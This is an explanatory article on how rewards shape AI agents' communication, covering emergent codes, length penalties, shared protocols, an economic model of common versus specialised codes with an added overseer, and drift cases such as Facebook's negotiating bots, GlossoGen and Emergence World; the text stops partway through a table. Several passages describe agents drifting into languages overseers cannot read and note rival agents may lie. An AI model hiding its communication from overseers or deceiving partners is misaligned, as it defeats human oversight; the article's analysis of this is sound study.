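# Rewarding specialised languages or shared protocols among AI agents

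## What does it mean to reward the way AI agents communicate?

AI agents often work in teams, and the people who build a team can influence how its agents communicate by choosing what to reward. They can reward results alone and leave the form of communication open, or they can encourage short messages. Either may lead the team to develop its own compact language. They can also reward agents for using a language or published protocol that outsiders understand. The choice affects how efficiently the agents communicate, whether an agent can work with one it hasn't worked with before, and whether a person can read the messages and check what the agents are doing.

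### Agents, messages and rewards

An agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and observes what follows. It may be a small neural network that controls a character in a game, or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to tools. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent did, and training adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that for language models the score comes from an external evaluator, most often a second model that imitates human judgements. The score can also come from a simple check. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), a team of language models exchanges text messages to reach an answer, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct or, for programming tasks, whether the code passes its tests. This is a task reward, which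 scores the result regardless of how the agents communicated.

A message is also an action, but in the setting of *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), other agents observe it and it has no direct effect on the world or the reward. It leads to reward only if another agent interprets it correctly and acts on it. If the receiver misreads a useful message, the sender gets no reward, and training makes that message less likely. So sender and receiver have to learn their code together, and the code they learn depends on which agents learned it together.

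Messages are of little use when everyone already has the same information. Foerster and colleagues point out that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees just part of the situation. Experimenters often create these conditions on purpose. In *Optima*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) took questions that require facts from more than one text and split the texts between two language-model agents, so that neither could work out the answer alone.

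### One round of a referential game

The standard small test of communication is the referential game, in which a sender describes one item and a receiver must pick it out from several. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a typical round. The sender, a neural network, gets two photographs, one of a dog and one of a car, and is told that the car is the target. It sends a single symbol from a fixed alphabet, which has no meaning at the start of training. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, then picks one. If it picks the car, both agents earn a reward.

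The networks play this game many times with pictures from about 500 categories, and training adjusts both according to the reward. Nobody specifies what any symbol should stand for.

After enough rounds the pair succeeds, but its symbols may not stand for things like "car". In 2018, Bouchacourt and Baroni took agents trained on photographs and tested them on blobs of random visual noise. The agents communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs. Their symbols probably encoded comparisons of shallow visual properties, such as which picture is brighter in some patch, and such a code might need only two symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that agents develop a code sufficient for the task, and that hoping for further virtues is "wishful thinking". Anyone who wants the code to be short, readable, or intelligible to a third agent has to provide for that separately.

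### Specialised, private and unreadable

An agent language may fit one task closely, be understood by only a few agents, or be unreadable to people. It can have one of these properties without the others, though discussions of agent languages often conflate them.

Air traffic control has a specialised language. A controller says "line up and wait" to put an aircraft on the runway and hold it there, and "squawk" followed by four digits to have the pilot set an identification code. The language is not private, because the phrases are in public manuals and every pilot learns them. A numerical format that every agent in a system could decode would be a common language for the agents, but people still could not read it. People already cannot read latent communication, in which one model passes its internal numerical states to another instead of text. *HyLaT* (2026) describes it as highly efficient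 but opaque to users.

Two agents could also come to use "the weather is fine" to mean "the check failed". The message would be in ordinary English, but no outsider would understand it.

| Language | Fits one task? | Only a few understand it? | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | No | No | Yes |
| Air traffic phrases | Yes | No | Partly; some need a manual |
| A numerical format that all machines share | No | No | No |
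| The symbols of one sender and receiver in a referential game | Yes | Yes | No |
| English words with secretly altered meanings | Not necessarily | Yes | Only in appearance |

A shared protocol, unlike these, is a set of published rules for the format and order of messages. Any developer can implement it, and it may leave agents free to choose the wording inside the messages.

### The choice as a formula

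A designer's options fit on one line:

total reward = task reward − *a* × message length + *b* × readability + *c* × success with unfamiliar partners

The designer sets the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, which are all zero or more. The formula combines terms that researchers have mostly used or measured separately.

Chen and colleagues measure message length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. They divide a conversation's token count by that of the longest conversation the agents produced on the same question, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

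Readability is harder to score, because asking people about every message would be slow and expensive. *Optima* instead gives a conversation a higher score the more probable it is under the language model as it was before training on the task. This is cheaper than asking people, but it measures how ordinary the wording is, so the agents with the weather code would score well.

The last term requires cross-play, which means testing agents with partners they did not train with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) defines a cross-play test in which a new team is formed with one member from each of several independently trained teams, and the score is averaged over the different ways of assigning members to roles. In one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, agents that had trained only with copies of themselves scored 172 with their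 usual partners and 36 with partners from other runs of the same method. The conventions at fault were habits of play rather than words, but a code that two agents invented together can fail with new partners for the same reason.

*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to the whole formula. Its training objective combines task success, compression, similarity to human language and consistency among agents. Consistency means that members of one team send similar messages at about the same moment. This favours a common language within the team, which is a weaker requirement than communicating successfully with unfamiliar agents. The weights depend on the task, with more on human language in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with specialist roles and less in a simple chase game. The weight on compression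 rises step by step during training, so that the agents find something useful to communicate before they shorten it. In one version of the chase game, this schedule cut the length of an episode from 9.6 steps to 8.7 and the bits sent by about a tenth, compared with fixed weights. Similarity to the human-language reference messages fell from 0.65 to 0.62, which is within the margin of error.

### Which weights favour which language

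This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms conflict. Suppose two agents can share a finding in plain English or in a code of their own, and either way they get the task right and earn a task reward of 1. The English message has length 1 and the coded message has length 0.2. English scores 0.9 for both readability and success with unfamiliar partners, while the code scores 0.1 for both.

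With all three weights at zero, both languages earn a reward of 1, and the choice between them comes down to chance or habit. With *a* at 0.5 and the others at zero, English earns 0.5 and the code earns 0.9. Raising *b* and *c* to 0.3 each, with *a* still at 0.5, gives English 1.04 and the code 0.96. The two languages differ by 0.8 on every term in this example, so English earns more exactly when *b* + *c* is greater than *a*.

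A high *a* therefore favours specialised languages, and a high *b* favours human language. A high *c* favours a common language, but which one depends on who the unfamiliar partners are. If they are people, or models that know only English, *c* also favours human language. If they are machines that share a numerical format, *c* rewards using that format, which doesn't help human readers. High values of both *a* and *c* favour a compact, public language, like the standard phrases used in air traffic control.

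Chen and colleagues removed terms from their reward one at a time, on two tasks and with three training methods. Without the length penalty, conversations used 2.7 to 6.3 times as many tokens, and accuracy barely changed in most of the six comparisons. Without the readability term, messages got shorter in five of the six comparisons and results got worse in all six, though sometimes only slightly, because the agents were leaving out information that their partners needed. At least in that system, readability helped the agents themselves, not only people reading the messages. However, both agents were copies of one model, which is about the easiest case for agents to understand each other.

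Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) describe a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of a length penalty in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They trained a small language model to turn structured records of events into English sentences. Many of these sentences work with or without the word "that", and people choose between the two versions by context. Without a training term to keep the model close to its original language, every length penalty they tried, even the smallest, led the model to produce the short version more than 98% of the time. With such a term, the preference for short versions grew gradually as the penalty rose. A single model wrote the sentences and no other agent had to understand them, so the experiment shows how a length penalty affects wording, but not how a team of agents would respond to one.

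### Where the incentives act

The formula describes training, but similar pressures exist elsewhere. A training reward changes the model itself, and the change carries over into later conversations.

Limits and instructions apply when a model is used and don't change the model itself. For example, an operator may pay for each token, cap the budget for a job, or write "be brief" in the prompt. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both images and text in a referential game with ten candidate images, without further training. When limited to one word per image, GPT-4o began to coin words, such as "Surfdog" for a photograph and "blorple" for a flag. On the flags, 46% of its words were new. When allowed two words, it coined almost none. Instructions can also encourage agents to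 work with outsiders. Chirra and colleagues gave their agents, language models that write and test programs, the written objective of coordinating with independently built partners. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so the *c* term was in effect part of the task description.

Commercial and legal incentives act on developers. A company that sells complete agent teams has little reason to make them intelligible to a rival's agents, but a company whose agents must negotiate bookings and purchases with other companies' agents has a strong reason to do so. Shared protocols such as MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, serve that need. A customer or regulator that insists on readable records has much the same effect as a higher *b*, even if nobody changes the training. These incentives also help determine which training rewards and limits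 a developer sets up.

### Starting from human language

In the older experiments, the agents began with no language. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes research on emergent language as placing agents without pretraining in an environment that stimulates them to invent a language. Researchers wanted to know whether a language would appear and what it would look like.

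Agents built on language models already know human language from pretraining and can use it from the first message, as *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that most existing systems rely primarily on natural language between agents. They grant that this supports human oversight, but they doubt that a medium designed for human minds suits machines that compute with long lists of numbers. But natural language is useful to researchers who simulate societies of agents, because it lets them read the interactions, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

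Today's question is usually whether agents stop using human language, and what pressures lead them to do so. Sometimes people encourage this deliberately. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, several language models create compact symbolic languages without regard for human readers, and the method keeps the languages that yield correct answers with fewer tokens. In other cases, the wording drifts during training although nobody asked for a new language. Whether a deliberately created language is worth adopting depends largely on how often the agents will use it and how hard it is to learn.

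## When is a specialised language worth more than a common one?

A specialised language saves effort each time teammates use it but takes extra effort each time someone outside the team has to understand it. Economists have modelled this trade-off in companies, where sales staff, engineers and accountants each have their own jargon. Crémer, Garicano and Prat presented the main model in *Codes in Organizations* (2005) and revised it as *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (2006), which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2007. Their workers are people, but the model requires only senders, receivers and a limited vocabulary, so much of it also applies to AI agents.

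### The cost of a code

In the model, a salesman meets a client and tells an engineer what the client needs. Each possible need is an event with a known frequency. The two workers share a code *C*, which divides the events among *K* words, the largest number they can learn. If there are more events than words, some words have to cover several events, and the engineer must work out which one the salesman meant. In an early draft, *Codes in Organizations* (2003), a salesman can report only that the customer is in the north of the city, so the engineer has to search the whole north.

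The average cost of understanding a message is

D(C) = p₁d(n₁) + p₂d(n₂) + … + p_K d(n_K)

Here n_k is the number of events that word *k* covers, and p_k is how often the salesman uses the word, which is the sum of the frequencies of its events. The function d(n) is the effort needed to find the right event among *n* possibilities, and it rises with *n*. The best code has the lowest D(C). Message length doesn't appear in the formula because every word takes the same effort to send.

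### Two teams, four events, two words

Suppose two teams each have two words for four events, and a word covering n events takes d(n) = n units of search. Team A meets the events with frequencies 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and Team B with frequencies 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Team A's best language gives event 1 its own word and uses the second word for the other three, which takes an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 units of search. Team B's best language gives event 4 its own word and also averages 1.6 units.

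Any optimal code gives frequent events precise words. If a frequent event belongs to a broad word and a rare event to a narrow one, exchanging the two events lowers the average search effort. Each word still covers as many events as before, so neither becomes harder to search, but the sender uses the narrow word more often. If Team A had given event 2 its own word and left event 1 in the group of three, its average search effort would be 2.8 per message, and exchanging the two events would reduce it by 1.2.

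A code that suits one team suits the other badly:

| How the two words divide the events | Cost of A's messages | Cost of B's messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone; 2, 3 and 4 together | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 and 2 together; 3 and 4 together | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 together; 4 alone | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

If both teams send the same number of messages, the best common code is the even split, at 2.0. If Team A sends more than two thirds of all messages, its own code becomes the best common code, because Team B sends too few messages to make much difference.

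Now let a share *s* of messages go to the other team. A receiver that doesn't know the sender's code learns nothing from the message and has to search all four events, at a cost of 4. With separate codes, the average message costs 1.6(1 − s) + 4s. The common code costs 2.0 whoever receives the message. The common code is therefore cheaper once *s* is above one sixth, that is, once more than one message in six crosses teams. In general the threshold is

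(common cost − own cost) / (unknown cost − own cost)

which here is 0.4 / 2.4.

The threshold depends on the kind of work the teams do. Suppose 97% of each team's messages concerned its favourite event and 1% concerned each of the others. The average message length in a team's own code would be 1.06, and separate codes would remain worthwhile until nearly a third of messages went between teams. If the favourite event made up only 40% of messages and each of the others 20%, the even split would already be the best code for each team, so a separate code would gain nothing.

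The figure of 4 applies to a receiver that knows it doesn't understand. A receiver that wrongly thinks it understands may do much worse. Koçak and Puranam (2022), in *Separated by a Common Language*, simulated agents that start with different codes and must develop a shared one. Communication suffered most when the codes attached the same labels to different things, and unlearning an old code was harder than learning a new one. The clashes likely to be hardest to recover from were between agents that had formed their codes in different tasks but with the same set of labels. Teams of language models are in that position if they all start from English and adapt its words to their own work. If the figure for a misunderstood message is 10 instead of 4, the common code is better once more than one message in 21 crosses teams.

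Misunderstandings between groups with different specialised languages can be deadly. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed everyone aboard. As Crémer and colleagues recount, an order barred aircraft from the zone until the fighters had cleared it. The Air Force took "aircraft" to include helicopters, but the Army pilots did not. Each side understood the order in its own code, so nobody had a reason to ask what "aircraft" meant.

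### Why the basic model rules out dialects

If everyone has the same capacity for words, the model rules out a compromise in which an engineer who serves two salesmen speaks to each in a slightly different code. The engineer has to know every word that either salesman uses, so with two codes the engineer runs out of capacity while each salesman still has some to spare.

Crémer and colleagues illustrate this with six events and workers who can each learn at most five words. One salesman divides the events into three pairs and the other into two groups of three, so the engineer has to learn all five words. With d(n) = n, every message costs 2 from the first salesman and 3 from the second. But all three workers could learn the same five words. Four events would then have a word each and the last two would share one, so messages about the first four would cost 1 and messages about the other two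 would cost 2. The general proof also replaces the two codes with a common one. Where the codes differ, the narrowest word they don't share can be added to the code that lacks it without giving the engineer more to learn, and repeating this step makes the codes identical.

The paper calls this result "too strong". If vocabulary had a price per word instead of a fixed limit, or if the engineer could learn more words than the salesmen, the salesmen would share some words and keep others for events that one of them meets much more often. The paper still predicts steeply falling returns from further dialects, because each one uses vocabulary that could have made a general code more precise.

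### When sharing a code pays

In the original model, teams with separate codes exchange no messages, so they can't help each other. Each team's engineer can serve one client per period. Suppose each team's salesman finds no client a quarter of the time, one client half the time and two clients a quarter of the time. Without a common code, the two teams together serve an average of 1.5 clients per period. With a common code, a busy team can pass its second client to an idle team, and the average rises to 1.625. Crémer and colleagues call this gain synergy. Synergy favours a common code, and so does similarity between the events the teams meet, because similar teams lose little precision by sharing words.

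A common code has vaguer words than a specialised one, so it is most attractive when vagueness is easy to clear up. The working paper's introduction lists a high cost of imprecise communication among the conditions that favour a common code, but the proof later in the paper correctly gives the opposite result, and the revised version lists a low cost.

We can check this with the two-team example. Suppose each client is worth 1 and each unit of search costs 0.3. A team with its own code then earns 1 − 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.52 per client, and a team with the common code earns 0.40, so sharing has to bring in 30% more clients to match the specialised team's earnings. If a unit of search costs 0.4, the teams earn 0.36 and 0.20 per client, and sharing has to bring in 80% more.

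Harmful misunderstandings can still favour a common code when they occur between teams that have to exchange messages anyway, as with the helicopters. Unknown or misread words from another team are a reason to share a code, but they have to be weighed against vague words within the shared code, which are a reason to specialise.

### When a translator is better

A company can also keep separate codes and hire a translator who knows both. In the model, the translator is a manager who receives a message in one team's code, works out exactly which event it describes, and passes that on in the other team's code. The translator costs a fixed amount, and the simplest version of the model assumes that the translator's own searching is free.

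Crémer and colleagues prove that, if the translator is cheap enough, the best arrangement depends on the cost of search. The teams should share a code when search is cheap, use the translator when search costs more, and keep their own codes and stop cooperating when search is very expensive, because even a translated message leaves the engineer some searching to do.

The two-team example has a similar middle range. A translated message from Team A costs Team B 2.8, not 1.6, because A's most common event is rare for B and falls under B's broad word. If the translator adds 0.1 to the cost of every message, translation has the lowest cost when between one message in twelve and one in four crosses teams. Below that range, too few messages cross to justify the added cost, and above it the common code costs less. If the translator adds 0.2 or more, translation never has the lowest cost. AI systems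 can use translators too, often as one layer of a larger design.

The theory predicts that as looking things up gets easier, companies will replace managers who act as translators with common codes. The paper's main illustration is Microsoft, which in 1994 had business units with their own financial categories and 18 separate personnel databases. After the company imposed common categories, managers could use one another's figures directly. The head of the German business objected that its own system captured the "nuances" of the German market. The model predicts that a common code will lose this kind of precision. The paper also cites studies in which companies that used more information technology gave more decisions to lower-level staff. These findings fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations, and the case studies were chosen to illustrate the theory.

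By the same reasoning, agents that can cheaply query a database or ask a follow-up question have less need of precise private words.

### Adding an overseer

In Crémer and colleagues' model, nobody outside the teams reads the messages. This part extends their model by adding an overseer, who reads a share *r* of the messages to check what the agents are doing.

Suppose the teams never write to each other, which removes the original reason for a common code. The overseer knows the common code but neither of the specialised ones, so reading a message takes 2 units of effort in the common code and 4 in a specialised one. If the overseer reads a fraction *r* of the messages, the total effort per message is 1.6 + 4*r* with separate codes and 2 + 2*r* with the common code. The common code takes less effort when *r* is above 0.2, meaning the overseer reads more than one message in five.

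With both kinds of outside reader, the common code is better when 6s + 5r is greater than 1. For example, if one message in ten crosses teams, the overseer has to read only a little over 8% of messages for the common code to be better.

In these figures, a unit of the overseer's effort counts the same as a unit of an agent's, but a person's time usually costs much more. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold with no cross-team traffic falls from one message in five to one in fifty. The figures also leave out the harm that an overseer might fail to notice in an unreadable message. Including it would lower the threshold further.

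However, this result holds only if the overseer doesn't know the specialised codes. An overseer who learns both teams' codes reads each message at a cost of 1.6, less than with the common code, so the specialised codes are better however much the overseer reads. A specialised code therefore need not be private if there is a reliable glossary. If the agents instead shared a numerical format that people can't read, the overseer's cost would still be 4 per message, and the agents would have given up their precise words without making oversight any easier.

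### Why teams may fail to adopt a good common code

In the model so far, one designer chooses the codes for everyone. In the working paper, but not the revised version, Crémer and colleagues also consider two firms that choose for themselves. They find that the first firm to choose will skew the common code towards its own needs, as far as it can without driving the other firm away.

Suppose that each team in the two-team example bears the cost of the messages it sends, and that six messages in ten cross teams. With separate codes, each team's cost is 3.04 per message. The even split would cut this to 2.0 for both. But if Team A chooses first, it can keep its own code and invite Team B to adopt it. Team B accepts because its cost falls to 2.8. Team A's cost falls to 1.6, and the average is 2.2 instead of 2.0. Both teams do better than with separate codes, but Team B does worse than under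 the even split because Team A chose first.

In the paper's version without switching costs, the firms adopt a common code whenever one would benefit both. Underinvestment appears when switching is expensive. Suppose switching costs a team 1.2 per message. Moving both teams to the even split isn't worth it, since each would save only 1.04. Moving only Team B to Team A's code would save the teams 1.68 in total, more than the 1.2 it costs. But 1.44 of that saving would go to Team A and only 0.24 to Team B, so Team B doesn't switch.

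Team A could pay Team B to switch codes and still be better off. According to the paper, firms probably can't write such a contract, because an outsider can't easily check which code people use. Staff may formally accept a code but keep using their own shortcuts.

The development of the B-2 bomber illustrates both problems and a way to overcome them. Northrop, Boeing, Vought and General Electric designed the aircraft with a common database and a strict set of rules for describing parts. They all adopted Northrop's system. Boeing was developing its own and was unenthusiastic about switching, so the US Air Force paid Boeing's and Vought's training costs. Independent developers of AI agents often lack a rich customer like the Air Force, which had an interest in the whole aircraft. They do have one advantage over the firms in the model, because software can check whether a message follows an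 agreed format, though it can't as easily check whether two agents mean the same thing by the words in the message.

### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

Language models don't have the small vocabulary that the case against dialects depends on. The token dictionary of Meta's Llama 3 models has 128,000 entries, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), and a model can combine these into any number of words. An agent that works with several teams could learn a dialect for each, much as an engineer with more capacity than the salesmen would be expected to.

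But extra vocabulary takes up input space when a model has to read the definitions each time. Tool definitions, which tell an agent what outside programs it can call and how, give an idea of how much, though they are longer than dictionary entries. At PayPal, the definitions of all available tools came to 140,200 tokens, which *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) puts at 70.1% of what a model with a 200,000-token limit can take in at once. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that 120 definitions took between 56,000 and 166,000 tokens, depending on the model. As definitions filled more of the available space, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

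Training can remove much of the need to explain a specialised language in the prompt. *NTILC* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns tools in compressed form, so the prompt doesn't grow as developers add tools. It may therefore be worth training agents on a dialect they will use for months, but a dialect needed only for an afternoon has to fit in the prompt.

A larger vocabulary also weakens the case for specialising. If the two teams have a third word, the best common code uses one word for event 1, one for event 4 and one for the two events between them. Its cost to each team is 1.2, the same as that of the team's own best three-word code. With four words, every event has its own name, so no searching is needed. Agents that can learn plenty of words can therefore have dialects, but they may not need dialects to be precise.

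Short messages are still scarce. An agent can describe any event exactly in English if it uses enough words, so precision requires longer messages instead of more searching. Crémer and colleagues leave message length to information theory, the mathematics of sending messages in as few symbols as possible, where frequent events get short names instead of precise ones. If Team A names all four events exactly in binary digits, its best code averages 1.5 digits per message, while the best common code for both teams averages 1.8. The specialised code still has an advantage, which matters because the agents' reward penalises length.

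Some evidence from larger populations suggests that partial dialects form. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied Moltbook, a discussion site where all the users are AI agents. They compared word frequencies in 42 topical forums over 18 weeks, using a measure of divergence that is zero when two forums use each word at the same rate. The average divergence between pairs of forums rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Yet long-term agents didn't grow more alike in their writing. New agents tended to post in forums whose style already resembled theirs, and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer. The forums' vocabularies moved apart largely because of who was posting, rather than because agents learned a dialect. The study covers one site and can't establish causes, and forums about different subjects will use different words anyway. It also doesn't show that the agents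 had trouble understanding one another.

The model also assumes that the salesman is honest and always sends the word that fits the client. AI agents working for rival companies may gain by lying, and a common code makes a lie easier to understand but no easier to detect.

It also assumes that an organisation can choose its code and will choose the best one. Language models seem to move towards efficient codes when they pass a language on. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, models started with random systems of colour names and, over repeated rounds of learning, reorganised them to balance simplicity and accuracy better. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of trade-offs found in human languages, while other leading models settled on simple systems. But these models did not take into account the needs of another team or an overseer, and neither do agents rewarded only for finishing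 their own task.

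## Why do agents drift away from ordinary language when only results are rewarded?

A task reward gives the same score to every message that leads to the same result. If two agents can finish a job equally well in English and in a code of their own, the reward gives them no reason to prefer English. Other pressures, such as a deadline, a penalty for each token or a quirk of the agents' design, then shape the messages.

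### Many codes earn the same reward

Suppose a sender has to report one of four events and has four symbols. It can assign one symbol to each event in 24 ways, and any of them earns the full reward if the receiver uses the same one. With ten events and ten English words, there are more than 3.6 million assignments, and only one gives every word its ordinary meaning.

The naming game rewards players only for agreeing on a name. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a version that Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli ran with people in 2015. Two players at a time named the same face and earned a reward if their names matched. They saw their partner's choice but not the rest of the group's. In groups where any two players could meet, one name spread until everyone used it, but where players could meet only certain others, local names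 sometimes survived.

Baronchelli and colleagues later found that groups of language models also settle on shared names. According to *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, this held for four different models, and a small group of agents committed to another name could get the whole population to adopt it. Agents earn the most reward by using the name most of their partners already use, so the reward keeps a convention in place only while most of the group follows it. Language models' use of English with each other is a convention of this kind, although pretraining strongly favours it from the start.

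### How a small pressure decides the form

Suppose an agent uses an English phrase with probability *p* and a shorter code word otherwise, and its partner understands both. The expected task reward is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 for any *p*. Chance may change *p* during training, but the reward doesn't push it in either direction.

Now suppose the English phrase earns δ less reward than the code word because it is longer. The expected reward is then highest when *p* is zero, however small δ is, though a smaller δ makes *p* fall more slowly. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that even their smallest length penalty made a model choose the shorter wording almost every time, unless another term kept it close to its original language.

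The usual term for that purpose penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. If β is the weight on this term, the best balance is

odds of English = original odds of English × e^(−δ/β)

Suppose the agent originally chose English 99% of the time and β is 0.1. It then chooses English 98.5% of the time when δ is 0.04, 64% when δ is 0.4, and 3% when δ is 0.8. The term makes the change gradual, but a large enough saving still overcomes it.

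These calculations assume that the partner already understands the code word. A newly coined word is riskier, because a misread message earns no reward for the task. In the made-up example from the first section, English has length 1, the code has length 0.2 and the length weight *a* is 0.5. English earns 0.5. The code earns 0.9 if the partner understands it and −0.1 if not, so it is worth using only if the partner understands it more than 60% of the time. If *a* is 0.05, the partner has to understand it more than 96% of the time.

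Agents that start from English have some protection against drift. They are more likely to begin with abbreviations whose meaning a partner can guess than with arbitrary symbols. They can drift further from English if they are good at guessing, or if they can agree on new words before using them.

### Agents that started without a language

In the early experiments, agents didn't start with English, and the codes they developed depended heavily on the details of the set-up. In 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel placed agents in a simulated world with landmarks and gave them private goals, such as getting another agent to a particular landmark. The agents could send one another abstract symbols, and Templeton, in *An A.I. Just Developed Its Own New Language*, describes the resulting languages as systematic and roughly grammatical. When the agents couldn't send symbols, they used pointing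 and other non-verbal signals.

The grammar depended partly on a second reward, which Mordatch and Abbeel gave agents for reusing symbols that were already popular. This kept the vocabulary small, and agents with few symbols have to combine them instead of giving each situation its own.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'naturally' In Multi-agent Dialog*, tested how much such restrictions matter. One agent saw one of 64 possible objects, which varied across four shapes, four colours and four styles. The other had to find out two of these properties by asking questions. When the agents had 64 symbols, the answering agent could name the whole object with one symbol and ignore the question. The pair did very well at the task with a code that had no separate words for "red" or "square".

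A code is compositional if its messages are made of parts with stable meanings, like "red" and "square" in "red square". Kottur and colleagues got a compositional code only after they cut the vocabulary to a few symbols and removed the answering agent's memory of earlier exchanges, so that it had to answer each question separately. Agents could succeed at the training task with or without a compositional code, but the restricted agents did better on combinations of attributes they hadn't seen before.

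Drift doesn't always shorten messages. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained a sender and receiver on items that appeared with very different frequencies. Human languages tend to have short words for common things, but these agents used messages close to the maximum length and gave the most common items the longest ones. Longer messages were easier for the receiving network to tell apart, and the sender wasn't penalised for length. When the researchers added a length penalty, common items got shorter messages, as in human languages.

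### What happened to Facebook's negotiating bots

The best-known case of drift involved bots that bargained over a set of items. Facebook researchers described them in *Deal or No Deal?*, published in June 2017. The bots first learned to negotiate in English by imitating people, then practised for a reward that depended only on the deal they made. When two bots kept learning from their conversations with each other, their English broke down. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), their messages turned into repetitive strings that scored well on the negotiating objective but read like nonsense.

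The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported that the researchers changed the training because the bots were moving away from human language. In the published method, only one bot learned from each conversation while its partner stayed fixed. The partner could handle only the kind of English it had learned from people, so a bot that strayed too far from that English risked losing the deal. The fixed partner therefore had some of the same effect as a reward for success with outsiders, without a separate term in the formula.

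News reports later described this as a company shutting down an AI out of fear of its secret language. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the study and was also one of Kottur's co-authors, worked hard to correct that account. The researchers had not rewarded the agents for staying in English, and they adjusted the experiment when they saw the result.

### GlossoGen: a language that develops under time pressure

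Today's language models write much better English than those bots did, and they can discuss their own conventions. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such agents would still drift away from English. GlossoGen is an open-source platform for communication tasks. By default, its agents can't run code or contact anything outside the task.

The main task, SaveVeyru, involves a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours and is dangerously ill. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by three of the researchers, explains that the task divides knowledge between a stranger and a doctor. The stranger is with the patient and can see its symptoms and how it responds to treatment, but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. The doctor knows the medicine but isn't there. The stranger must describe the symptoms and the doctor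 must reply with instructions, and the Veyru gets worse if they take too long to communicate.

The agents play repeated rounds, so a convention that saves time in one round can save it again in later ones. Nobody tells them to write in code, and they have no one to hide their messages from. Even if *a* in the reward formula were zero, the agents would still have a reason to be brief, because the deadline makes long messages harmful to the result. A designer who rewards only results may therefore create a length penalty without writing one into the formula.

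The agents began in plain English, then developed their own vocabularies and grammars. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) reports that in one experiment, an instruction that started as a full English sentence shrank over several rounds to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the new languages, which people couldn't understand, as compositional and morphologically productive. Morphologically productive means that agents could form new words from meaningful pieces, much as an English speaker who knows "unlock" can make sense of "unfriend".

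The researchers identify three conditions that were essential for a new language to develop: pressure to communicate efficiently, strong models, and a "postmortem" between rounds in which the agents could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions.

A possible reason all three matter is that they make new words more useful or less risky. Time pressure makes a shorter message more valuable. A strong model is better at inventing a usable system and at working out what a partner meant. The postmortem lets both agents change at once, so neither has to risk using a word the other doesn't know. This explanation goes beyond the reported results but fits them. It would also explain why people who study agents in brief one-off conversations may see little drift.

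Agents found it easier to learn an existing language than to create one. New agents picked up the language from seeing it in use, without a postmortem, and took an active part in learning it. Weaker models that couldn't have started a language could learn one that stronger models had developed, so adding a less capable agent to a team doesn't necessarily bring the team back to English.

An earlier experiment, *Searching for Structure* (2024), gave language models artificial languages that had no structure at first. As the models learned these languages and used them in a referential game, the languages gained enough structure for two agents to communicate. Passing a language from one generation of agents to the next also made it easier to learn. GlossoGen adds the step before this, in which agents that already share English create the new language themselves.

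SaveVeyru is well suited to a specialised language, since similar emergencies recur, every second counts and the same roles exchange the same kinds of information. Agents that do a different job each day would get less use out of each new word. The experiment shows that current models can develop a language under these conditions, but not how often working teams meet them.

### Emergence World: slang without a deadline

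In Emergence World, a simulation by the New York company Emergence, agents developed odd expressions even though no task like SaveVeyru pushed them towards brevity. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes the platform and its first run. Agents live in a virtual town for weeks, with jobs, votes, diaries and lasting memories of events and relationships. Each agent has goals tied to its role, but the town has no overall goal. Agents must earn energy through their actions to survive.

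The findings about language come from a second run, which the company published in September 2026. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reports that the run lasted 16 days and had eight worlds of ten agents each. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth mixed several. In three of the worlds, the share of messages that the company's researchers couldn't understand rose steeply within days.

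| World | Messages the researchers couldn't understand | An expression from that world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly 55% at the peak | "True Kintsugi", which the researchers couldn't decipher |
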